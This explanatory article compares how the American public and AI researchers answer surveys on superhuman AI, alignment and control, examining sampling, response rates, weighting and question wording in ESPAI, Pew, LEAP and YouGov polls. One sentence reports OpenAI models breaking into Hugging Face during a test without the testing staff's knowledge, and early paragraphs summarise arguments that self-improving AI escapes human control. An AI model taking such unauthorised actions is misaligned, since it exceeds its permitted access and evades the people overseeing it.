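# How the public and AI researchers answer surveys on superhuman AI, alignment and control

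## The three questions and the surveys that ask them

Pollsters ask the general public, mostly in the United States, about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), and research groups ask the people who build or study AI for forecasts. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues trace the practice of surveying these experts back to 2009 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Many of the questions to both groups are about jobs, false information and regulation. Fewer are about superhuman AI, and these cover three claims: that AI will exceed human intelligence, that its aims may not match human values, and that people may fail to keep control of it.

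Those who expect AI to wipe out humanity usually hold all three views. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are the clearest example. According to the summary in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, they argue that human ability is not a limit for AI, that the goals AI picks up in training stop mattering once it can rewrite itself, and that engineers have no way to inspect its plans.

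A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Someone may expect machines to overtake people within ten years and also expect them to want roughly what people want. Someone else may think the machines' aims will go wrong but trust engineers to notice and switch them off. A third person may worry about control while doubting that AI will ever be very clever. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, and that the staff running the test had not known. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article on insider.gr recounts the episode. A person can consider this a lapse of control without thinking those models are more intelligent than people.

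A group can be nearly certain that AI will surpass people and still give catastrophe a low probability without contradicting itself. A hypothetical respondent might put 80 percent on AI surpassing people, 50 percent on its aims then departing from human values, and 40 percent on people then failing to control it. The probability of all three happening is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 16 percent. Readers therefore can't infer a group's views on alignment or control from its views on superhuman AI.

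### What the terms mean

Survey designers pick a specific threshold because "more intelligent than people" is too loose for a forecast. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has the longest record. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, uses the term in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Grace and colleagues define HLMI as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Respondents leave aside tasks that inherently require a human, such as sitting on a jury. They judge feasibility, not adoption, so a robot surgeon counts once somebody could build it, even if no hospital buys one. AI Impacts also asks about full automation of labor (FAOL), which is defined by occupations instead of tasks, and respondents give much later dates for it.

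In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of American adults, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) also asked about high-level machine intelligence, but they defined it as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. This threshold is much easier to reach than AI Impacts'. The median human cannot draft a commercial contract well, so a program that drafts a mediocre one might meet Zhang and Dafoe's standard on that task. To meet AI Impacts' standard, it would have to draft contracts better and more cheaply than lawyers. AI Impacts' definition also requires machines to do this for every task, rather than almost all.

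Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the more familiar term but the less settled one. It refers roughly to AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Keep the Future Human's *Chapter 4* says that nobody has defined it very well, and mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to $100 billion of revenue. A survey that uses the term therefore has to define it. When the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, it described AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll. That definition doesn't require the system to be cheap or to do physical work, so a researcher could consistently hold that AGI is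 here and that HLMI is decades off.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Cybernews asked about it by name. AI Impacts asked about a similar idea without using the word: how likely it is that AI "vastly better than humans across all professions" will exist two years after HLMI, and thirty years after. Asking in two steps usefully separates researchers who think human-level AI is far away from those who think it is near but that progress will stall there.

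Alignment is the match between what an AI system aims at and what people want or value. "Aim" here means the outcome the system's behavior tends toward, and doesn't imply feelings or wishes. A misaligned system need not be hostile. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts asked researchers in its 2024 wave how much concern a very powerful AI with wrongly set goals deserves. That phrase describes the usual worry fairly well. This definition doesn't specify whose values count. A system that faithfully serves a criminal is aligned with its user and nobody else, and surveys generally treat that danger separately, as misuse.

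Control is people's ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system. Control and alignment can each partly make up for a lack of the other, since a system with bad aims does limited harm while someone can still shut it down, and a system with good aims needs less watching. Pollsters use the word "control" more loosely. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, found that about the same share of the public and of experts want more control over how AI is used in their own lives. That result concerns people's say over the technology, such as whether a bank may use AI on a loan application, rather than whether engineers could stop a system that resisted them. Zhang and Dafoe's question on whether AI and robots "require careful management" is closer to the second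 meaning, but people can agree that AI needs careful management without expecting anyone to provide it.

### Who has asked what

AI Impacts has run ESPAI four times, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes it as the largest and longest-running survey of its kind. Its respondents are researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences and in the leading journals. Other surveys of specialists include a broader range of people or are much smaller. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts on their familiarity with safety ideas and their reactions to safety arguments, with results in 2025. That survey is easy to confuse with a later study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. For that study, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people at leading companies and universities, so its results are themes and rough counts, not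 poll percentages.

The polling firm YouGov fielded Zhang and Dafoe's survey of the public and has since run many shorter polls, as well as trackers that repeat a question at intervals. One of the polls, for Yahoo News in October 2025, included questions on both loss of control and the destruction of humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

Only a few projects survey both groups. Pew did so in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute does so regularly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts from experts, the public and superforecasters, who are generalists who forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a study in which Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public about the same set of AI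 scenarios.

In the table, a dash marks a subject that does not figure among a survey's main published results.

| Survey | When | Who answered | Will AI surpass people? | Will its aims match human values? | Will people keep control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, run by AI Impacts | 2016, 2022, 2023, 2024 | AI researchers: 352, 738, 2,778 and 1,580 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but tied to extinction or disempowerment |
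| Zhang and Dafoe | June 2018 | 2,000 US adults | Yes | As one of 13 governance challenges | Only whether AI needs careful management |
| Pew: McClain and colleagues | August to October 2024 | 5,410 US adults; 1,013 AI experts | — | — | Personal control only |
| Field's survey | Published 2025 | 111 AI experts | — | Through safety arguments | Through safety arguments |
| LEAP | Monthly since June 2025 | 339 experts; 60 superforecasters; about 1,400 US adults | Yes, as forecasts of progress | Among the topics planned at the start | Only as the risk of a catastrophe |
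| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | — | — | Yes |
| Karger and colleagues | Published 2026 | 69 economists; 52 AI specialists; 38 superforecasters; 401 members of the public | Yes, as scenarios to 2030 | — | — |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 researchers | Yes | — | Through a question on self-improving AI |

Fewer people answer each ESPAI question than the survey's totals suggest. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts sends most questions to a random 5 to 50 percent of respondents, according to its methods *FAQ*. Of the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey, 1,714 gave dates for HLMI and 774 for full automation. The smaller samples make the results less precise but should not bias them, because questions are assigned at random.

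In the table, only Pew, LEAP and Karger's team put the same questions to both the public and specialists. Pew's shared questions, the best known, cover jobs, regulation and everyday use, and its headline results include nothing on superhuman AI or alignment. LEAP and Karger's team do ask how far AI will advance, but mostly through forecasts and dated scenarios rather than by asking directly whether machines will surpass people.

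Surveys have asked the public and AI researchers different questions about control. The Yahoo News/YouGov poll asked the public how likely it was that AI would become so advanced that humans could no longer control it. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports a survey question about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as a cause of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Researchers who think people will lose control of AI but avoid those outcomes would give a low number on the AI Impacts question and answer "very likely" to the YouGov one.

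Pollsters have asked the public least about alignment. In the table, only Zhang and Dafoe come close, with value alignment as one of 13 problems that governments and companies might need to manage. Respondents can rate a problem as important and still expect someone to solve it. Pollsters probably ask so little about alignment because it is hard to poll. People who have never thought about losing control of AI can understand a question about it immediately, but a question about wrongly set goals needs a paragraph of explanation, which can easily influence the answer. Researchers have been answering survey questions about alignment for years, but there are very few answers from the public to compare with theirs.

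### When two figures can be compared

A gap between the public's and researchers' survey results is evidence of a difference in opinion only if both groups answered the same question, in the same format, at about the same time. Few comparisons in circulation meet all three conditions.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how hard it is to compare two surveys, even when one borrows its question from the other. The organizers of an event at Harvard University asked their audience a question from the 2023 ESPAI about the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Before the event, the audience's median answer fell in the band from 40 to 60 percent, while the median among the researchers in the ESPAI had been 5 percent. The paper lists several possible explanations besides a difference of opinion. The organizers had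 added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which prompts people to imagine AI development with nothing in its way. Their audience chose from bands, whereas the researchers had typed in a number. More than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys. And people who go to an evening event about AI risk are not a random sample of any population. Any of these could account for part of the gap, and there is no way to tell how much.

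Dates matter more here than in most polling because researchers' views change quickly. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the date by which they gave HLMI an even chance of arriving moved thirteen years earlier, on an almost unchanged question. A difference between a public poll from one of those years and an expert survey from the other may therefore mostly reflect the passage of time. AI Impacts collected the answers to the 2024 ESPAI in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, as Portfolio notes, so a newspaper that sets them beside a public poll from the month of publication is comparing opinions some 21 months apart. Pew's experts answered within about eleven weeks of its public sample, which is close enough for most purposes.

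Answer format is the easiest condition to overlook, because percentages all look alike. When YouGov offers choices such as "somewhat likely" and "very likely," it publishes the share of people who chose an answer, whereas when AI Impacts asks for a probability, it publishes a typical researcher's estimate. If 60 percent of the public call an outcome likely and the median researcher gives it a 10 percent chance, the 50-point difference is meaningless. A fair comparison would need either the share of researchers who call the outcome likely or the probability that the median member of the public would give.

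Zhang and Dafoe's survey comes closest to matching the researchers' questions on superhuman AI. They asked for a probability, as AI Impacts does, but they used a lower threshold, and the nearest ESPAI wave was two years earlier. If the gap between the groups is large, the two surveys can roughly show which group expected human-level machines sooner, but not by how many years.

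## Who counts as an expert and who stands for the public

Survey organizers start with a list of people and invite some or all of them. A fraction respond, and the organizers turn their answers into a percentage or a date, sometimes weighting some answers more heavily than others. Two teams can ask "AI experts" the same question and report different results only because they started with different lists.

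### Choosing the experts

For the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues identified about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. In 2022 they had contacted only a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, because another survey team was contacting the other half. The longer list probably didn't change the results much. In 2023, forecasts by people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML differed from everyone else's by only about three months for the arrival of HLMI, though by about six years for the full automation of labor.

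Choosing experts from a publication list keeps the organizers' preferences out of the selection, but some of the results are odd. The list includes a doctoral student with one co-authored paper but not an engineer who trains models at a company that has stopped publishing. It also leaves out people who publish only on AI ethics. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that AI Impacts omits FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on that subject.

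For Pew's survey, McClain and colleagues listed authors and speakers at 21 conferences, ranging from NeurIPS and AAAI to the AI in Finance Summit New York and the AI and Big Data Expo. Someone who gave a talk about selling AI to banks could count as an expert without having done research. They kept only people living in the United States, leaving 8,377 names and 7,933 email addresses. Brian Kennedy, a senior researcher at Pew, says in its *Q&A* that Pew restricted the list to make the experts easier to compare with the American public.

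LEAP's organizers set out to recruit prominent people. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complain that public debates about AI rarely produce forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong, and they set up the panel to collect such forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it has 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Of the computer scientists, 41 are professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Fewer than a quarter of LEAP's experts are computer scientists, and the largest group comes from think tanks and similar bodies, so the "median expert" cited in a newspaper may well be an economist or a policy analyst.

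To check whether this mixture matters, the institute compared the four groups two at a time on every question about AI progress. It found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, which it considers close to what chance would produce, though chance alone would produce about 20. Most groups had only 70 or so people, so the comparisons could also have missed moderate differences. The mixture probably doesn't distort LEAP's forecasts of progress very much, but the same may not hold for questions about alignment or catastrophe, where the professions may disagree more.

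### How many answered

| Survey | Starting list | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2022 | Random half of the 2021 authors at two conferences | 738 | 17% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues, with 18,459 working addresses | 2,778 | 15% |
| Pew experts, 2024 | US-based authors and speakers at 21 conferences, with 7,933 addresses | 1,013 | About 13% |
| LEAP experts, second wave, 2025 | Panel of 339 prominent specialists | 277 | About 82% of the panel |
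| Pew public, 2024 | 5,961 members of a panel recruited from random addresses | 5,410 | 91% of those members, 3% overall |
| LEAP public, second wave, 2025 | Panel of about 1,400 engaged participants | 1,022 | About 73% of the panel |
| Yahoo News/YouGov, 2025 | Volunteer panel | 1,770 | None in the usual sense |

The LEAP counts come from *Wave 2* (2025). LEAP's high percentages are not comparable with ESPAI's because they exclude everyone who turned down the original invitation to join the panel.

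The response rates for the first and latest ESPAI waves are less clear. AI Impacts says in its methods FAQ that the 2016 rate was somewhat higher than the 2023 rate. For 2024, it mentions in passing that tens of thousands of people did not respond. If that means at least 20,000, the 1,580 who answered were less than 8 percent of those invited, or about half the 2023 rate.

A response rate of 15 percent is respectable for such a survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26 percent, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10 percent. According to AI Impacts, a similar 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4 percent.

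The two American teams tried to raise their response rates in nearly opposite ways. AI Impacts described its subject vaguely, as "the future of AI progress." It tested a $50 reward on a small group, then offered it to everyone, and sent at least four reminders. Pew's first batches of invitations drew very few responses, so McClain and colleagues waited for the academic year to begin, added a $25 gift card and rewrote the invitation to emphasize its topic. The new wording probably attracted people who like talking about AI, so Pew's experts may be more interested in the subject than the people on its list as a whole, though readers can't check this from the published figures.

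### From answers to a published figure

Pollsters use weighting to correct a sample that doesn't match the population. If young men are 10 percent of adults but only 5 percent of respondents, each young man's answer counts double. This requires knowing the makeup of the population, and no one has a census of AI experts. Pew therefore left its experts' answers unweighted and warns that the results represent only the people who responded.

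The lack of weights can affect the results substantially. Among Pew's experts, 63 percent of men but only 36 percent of women expected AI to be good for the United States, compared with 56 percent of all experts. Those figures imply that about a quarter of the respondents were women. If women made up half of the field, the same answers would give a figure near 50 percent. Pew's margin of error for the experts, plus or minus 3.1 points, covers only random sampling error, not error from having too many or too few of one group in the sample.

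ESPAI also gives each researcher's answers equal weight, but its dates go through more processing. Each researcher supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2030, 50 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2080. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each researcher's three points, which gives a probability for every year. They then average the curves and publish the year in which the average reaches 50 percent.

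This differs from the date the typical researcher gives. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95, 50 and 5 percent. The average is 50 percent, so the group's date is 2047, although two of the three would have named a very different year. The method also gives a lot of influence to people who think HLMI will never arrive. Grace and colleagues enter "never" as 100 million years, which adds practically nothing to the average in any year of interest. If a third of researchers answered "never," the rest would have to reach an average of 75 percent before the group reached 50. The survey's figures for catastrophe are simply medians and means of the percentages people entered.

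### Three ways to find the public

Pew's public sample comes from its American Trends Panel, a group of people who have agreed to take surveys regularly. Pew recruits them by mail, using addresses drawn at random from a US Postal Service file that covers between 90 and 98 percent of the population. In each household, it picks the adult with the next birthday. Nearly every adult in the country therefore has some chance of being selected. Pew interviews a few members by telephone so that people who don't use the internet can take part.

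In August 2024, 91 percent of the panelists whom McClain and colleagues invited took the survey, but the response rate was 3 percent after counting everyone who had ignored the original letter or later left the panel. *Methodology* (McClain, 2026) reports the same 3 percent for a Pew survey on AI in February 2026, in which 5,119 of 5,854 panelists took part. By that count, Pew's well-regarded public sample has a much lower response rate than ESPAI, whose 15 percent has had to be defended.

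A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who don't respond would have answered differently. Households that declined Pew's mailed invitation were turning down a general-purpose panel, so their opinion of AI can hardly have influenced the decision. Pew then weights the answers by gender, race, ethnicity, party, education and other characteristics. The people who declined ESPAI knew the survey was about AI, and AI Impacts had no population figures it could use to correct for their absence.

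YouGov's panelists are volunteers, not a random sample, so there is no response rate to compare with Pew's 3 percent, and YouGov relies entirely on weighting to make them resemble the country. Weighting can correct the share of older people or college graduates, but it can't easily correct for the fact that people who sign up to answer questions online are likely to be more comfortable with computers than people of the same age and education who don't. It is unclear how much this affects answers about superhuman AI. The same uncertainty applies to Zhang and Dafoe's survey, whose respondents also came from YouGov.

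LEAP's public sample is even more unusual. The Forecasting Research Institute says it consists largely of "especially engaged participants in previous research," reweighted to represent the United States. Weighting may give the panel the right proportion of 70-year-olds, but the ones it includes are still people who enjoy making forecasts. That helps if the aim is to collect careful probabilities from people without expertise, but it makes the panel a less convincing guide to what Americans think. If engaged people tend to follow AI news and think more like experts, LEAP will understate the gap between experts and the ordinary public.

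Elon University's study of 2023 to 2024 has the opposite weakness. Its Imagining the Digital Future Center asked a nationally representative sample of US adults how AI would affect 15 aspects of life and society by 2040. It also asked experts around the world similar questions, in what it calls a non-scientific canvass. Privacy was the top worry of both groups, with 79 percent of the experts and 66 percent of the public expecting more harm than good. The gap was much wider on wealth inequality, at 70 percent of experts and 37 percent of the public. The public was more worried than the experts about jobs, at 55 percent to 43 percent. The center also describes the experts as more worried about personal relationships, although it lists 46 percent for both groups.

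The 33-point gap on inequality may be real, but the study doesn't show whether it reflects the opinions of technology experts in general or only of those who answer this center's questions. The public sample was also American, while the experts came from many countries. The topics are everyday ones, so the comparison provides no direct evidence about views on superhuman AI, alignment or control.

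### Did worried researchers fill in the survey?

The most serious doubt about ESPAI is participation bias. If researchers who worry about AI are more likely to take part than those who find the worry silly, the survey will exaggerate the field's concern even if many people answer. This doubt applies most to the median 5 percent chance that researchers give to human extinction or a similar outcome.

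Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to take part because many of them took the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective." Mitchell declined because she generally ignores email from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the survey attracts junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard." The same article reports suspicion of AI Impacts' funding, some of which comes from backers of effective altruism, a movement that counts AI among the main threats to humanity's survival.

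AI Impacts replies that most recipients couldn't have chosen to take part because of their views about extinction, since the invitation was vague and mentioned no risks. This is a good point, but the emails also included the organizers' names and links to earlier surveys, which could have revealed the topic. Dietterich said the questions were slanted "as in previous years," so he evidently knew the survey already. AI Impacts says that few researchers recognize it. When it tried different logos and affiliations in 2022, the response rate hardly changed, though Katja Grace admits that this wasn't a careful experiment.

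People can also leave once they see the questions. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they made up only about 3 percent of all those who didn't respond. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end. As a worst case, AI Impacts supposes that the missing 5 percent were the least worried people of all and that another 5 percent skipped the extinction question for the same reason. The median answer to that question would still be 5 percent.

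That argument is sound for 2023 but not for 2022, when only 73 percent of respondents finished. The same worst case for 2022 would put the true median at about the 32nd percentile of the people who finished, which could be far from their median answer. People presumably dropped out for many different reasons, so the worst case is unlikely, but it could distort the 2022 figures much more than the 2023 ones.

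Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee, so Mitchell was right that eminent people are scarcer in the survey. The paper's abstract says that most groups responded at similar rates, which understates these differences.

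The scarcity of highly cited researchers seems to matter little for this question. In the whole sample, 58 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes from HLMI, such as extinction, compared with 59 percent of those with at least 1,000 citations. Industry and academic researchers had the same median on extinction. Time in the field makes more difference, since the share was 48 percent among people with twenty or more years in their current field. None of this directly tests whether worried researchers were more likely to answer. Two professors of the same age, sex and citation count can hold opposite views on extinction, and these comparisons would not reveal it if only the worried one answered.

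The best part of the reply is a reanalysis of the 2023 data. AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, for whom it had at most "come up in conversation a few times." These respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey out of passion for the subject, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was also 5 percent. Respondents who had thought about the subject a lot did give a higher median, 9 percent, and outnumbered those who had thought little about it by 1,113 to 621, according to Grace and colleagues.

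(One loose end remains in the paper's appendix. It reports that 71 percent of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance, and it also gives 5 percent as the median for people who had thought more. If these are the same people, one of the two figures must be wrong.)

The reanalysis is convincing on whether worried people flooded the survey, but less so on whether skeptics are missing from it. People who have barely thought about the issue can't stand in for people who have thought about it for decades and concluded that it is nonsense, and Dietterich's refusal suggests that some of these skeptics are absent. In 2024 AI Impacts invited non-respondents to explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve did, and two gave reasons related to their opinions. AI Impacts says such people could make up about 10 percent of non-respondents, though it doubts the share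 is that high.

Suppose 10 percent of the 2023 non-respondents stayed away because of their views and would all have put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 5 percent, while the other non-respondents resemble those who answered. The share of the field giving at least 5 percent would then fall from 58 percent to about 53. The median would stay at 5 percent, but the margin is not large. Respondents were only 15 percent of those contacted, so the median for the whole field would drop below 5 percent if fewer than about 49 percent of non-respondents would have given a figure of 5 percent or more. That threshold is nine points below the share among respondents, and a difference of that size between people who answer a survey and people who don't would not be extraordinary.

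AI Impacts has therefore shown that a large part of the field, not just a small group of alarmed researchers, gives extinction or a similar outcome a non-negligible chance. The exact median is less certain, and a true value of 3 percent would be consistent with everything in the reply. The evidence also comes almost entirely from the 2023 survey. If the response rate did fall by half in 2024, AI Impacts would need to repeat these checks before relying on them for the newer figures.

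### Which countries the answers come from

ESPAI's respondents come from all over the world. Of the researchers who estimated in 2023 when HLMI would arrive, and whose region of undergraduate study Grace and colleagues report, 624 had studied in Asia, 499 in Europe, 414 (about a quarter) in North America and 72 elsewhere. Most polls of the public on these subjects cover adults in the United States or the United Kingdom. A comparison of ESPAI with an American poll is therefore between a largely non-American group of researchers and an entirely American public.

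This matters because researchers' answers differ by where they studied. Those who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all other respondents combined. That gap is nearly as large as the 13-year shift in the overall forecast between 2022 and 2023. Asian-educated researchers also gave earlier dates than North American-educated ones in 2016 and 2022, so the difference is not confined to one wave. Their median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for researchers educated in Europe or North America. Their median probability of extremely good outcomes was also higher, at 15 percent compared with 10 percent for the North American-educated group.

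People in Asia also answered the survey less often, at 84 percent of the average rate. Correcting for this would make the HLMI date slightly earlier and the risk estimates slightly higher, the opposite of what critics of the survey suspect.

Where someone took their first degree is only a rough guide to where they live now. A researcher who studied in Beijing and works in California counts as Asian by this measure, but Pew would count the same person as a US-based expert. Restricting ESPAI to people with North American degrees would therefore not reproduce Pew's population. That group would still be fairer to compare with an American poll than the full sample, and it would probably give a later date for HLMI. The cause of the regional difference is unknown. People in Asia may generally expect more from AI than Americans do, in which case part of any gap between ESPAI's researchers and the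 American public would reflect differences between countries.

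## How wording and answer format change the results

Two equally good samples of researchers can give different answers if the questions differ. AI Impacts can measure part of this effect because it randomly assigns researchers different versions of its ESPAI questions. The groups should hold similar opinions on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference.

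### Asking for a year or for a probability

ESPAI uses two question formats to ask when researchers expect HLMI. Half of the researchers get fixed probabilities and estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half get fixed years and estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each researcher keeps the same format throughout the survey. Someone with settled beliefs about HLMI should give answers that fit the same probability curve in either format.

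In the 2023 survey reported by Grace and colleagues, researchers asked to name years put a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, at about 2040. Those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away, at about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Asking about fixed years also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

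There are two possible reasons, though both are guesses. The first format may make it awkward to express doubt that HLMI will ever arrive. A doubter asked when the chance will reach 90 percent is encouraged to name some year, and so to treat HLMI as something that will arrive eventually. In the fixed-years format, the same doubter can enter 5, 10 and 30 percent, and the fitted curve then doesn't reach 50 percent until well after the last date. Respondents may also take the dates offered as a sign of what the organizers consider a reasonable range.

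This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. The difference in format doesn't explain that move, because AI Impacts used both formats in both years. Even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022. Changes within ESPAI are therefore more reliable than any single date it produces. Format can more easily distort comparisons with the public. Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans for probabilities, so their results are best compared with the researchers' fixed-years answers. If the combined date were used instead, part of any gap would come from the difference in format.

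### Tasks or occupations

The wording of the milestone matters more than the answer format. HLMI covers every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL) covers every occupation. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, a world with HLMI should already have FAOL or be close to it. Yet in 2023 researchers estimated a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL only by 2116.

The gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022, although the FAOL date moved from 2136 to 2164 and then to 2116. The two forecasts are much closer for the earliest plausible arrival. In 2023, researchers gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037.

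Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. If the two terms describe the same event, the difference is a framing effect, in which different wordings of the same question get different answers. Researchers may also see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. The questions differed in other ways too. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption." Before the FAOL question, researchers had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then think of an occupation that would be among the last automated and estimate a date for it.

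The last of these differences looks like the best explanation. A researcher who has just named psychotherapist as one of the last human jobs, and predicted that it will be automated in 2120, can hardly give an earlier date for FAOL. The HLMI question includes the same hard cases in the words "every task," but a researcher thinking of writing code or reading scans can easily overlook them. The assumption about disruption seems too weak to explain the 69-year gap, because most researchers would have to expect wars or similar disasters to delay science by decades.

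A third method gives a date close to the HLMI one. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Extending that rate gives a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because the method estimates each area separately, and HLMI won't arrive until the slowest area reaches human level.

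A journalist can therefore use the same survey to report accurately that researchers expect machines to outdo people at everything by the middle of this century, or that they expect some jobs to be safe until the next century.

### Three versions of the extinction question

AI Impacts also varies its question about human extinction. Each researcher gets one of three versions, and all of them cover "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as well as extinction. The 2023 results were:

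| Cause and time limit | Researchers who answered | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

(The paper's main text describes the last column as the share giving "greater than 10%," while its abstract says "at least." The abstract must be right. If 51 percent had answered the second version with more than 10 percent, the median for that version would be above 10.)

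The answers to the first and third versions are consistent. An event is less likely to happen within a century than to happen at all, and fewer researchers gave the time-limited version a high probability. The answers to the second version conflict with those to the first. AI could cause extinction through loss of control, but also if a government or a terrorist deliberately used it to kill people. Every case that counts under the second version also counts under the first, so the second can't be more probable. A researcher who gives 10 percent to extinction through loss of control and 5 percent to extinction through AI in general has made a mistake.

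Nobody answered both versions, so no researcher is known to have given the narrow version a higher probability than the broad one. Comparing random groups only gives information about the population they were drawn from. If all researchers were consistent, the share giving at least 10 percent to the narrow version could not be larger than the share giving at least 10 percent to the broad one. If the true shares are 51 percent for the narrow version and 47 percent for the broad one, at least 4 percent of researchers would contradict themselves if asked both questions.

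The share of researchers who answered at least 10 percent was 47 percent in one group and 51 percent in the other. The true shares may not differ at all, since chance alone would produce a gap of four points or more about one time in ten with groups of this size. The medians make the difference look bigger than it is. People answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion that takes this share past half can double the median from 5 percent to 10.

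Still, the same pattern of 5 and 10 percent appeared in 2022, in groups of about 150, which makes chance a somewhat less convincing explanation. Psychologists have long known that people sometimes judge a detailed story to be more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, and "inability to control" is a more specific cause than "AI advances". Some researchers may also have read the second version as asking how likely extinction is if people can't control AI. On that reading, 10 percent is consistent with 5 percent for the first version.

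The median answer to each of the three versions was at least 5 percent, and AI Impacts concludes only that. The medians don't show that researchers consider loss of control twice as dangerous as AI in general, though a reader could easily draw that conclusion from them.

### "Likely" without a number

Public polls rarely include such tests, so their inconsistencies are harder to explain. In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely five predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future."

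| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% |
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 64% |
| AI will help solve problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change | 15% | 45% | 60% |
| AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it | 25% | 38% | 63% |
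| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% |

The first and fourth predictions seem to conflict. YouGov put both to the full sample (it labels the questions that only half of the sample received), so the same people answered them. The two shares add up to 124 percent, so at least 24 percent of Americans called both predictions likely, give or take a point for rounding. The overlap could be as high as 61 percent. By the same calculation, at least 20 percent of every age group called both likely.

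These people are not necessarily confused, since someone can fear losing control of AI without thinking it clever. Jerry Hildenbrand, a columnist who wrote about the poll in Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'*, says he would have answered mostly as the majority did. He thinks that machines aren't intelligent at all, but that AI could still ruin society by producing fakes that people believe. (His column nonetheless opens by telling readers that most Americans expect AI to surpass ordinary people, a few lines above the 61 percent who think it likely that it never will.)

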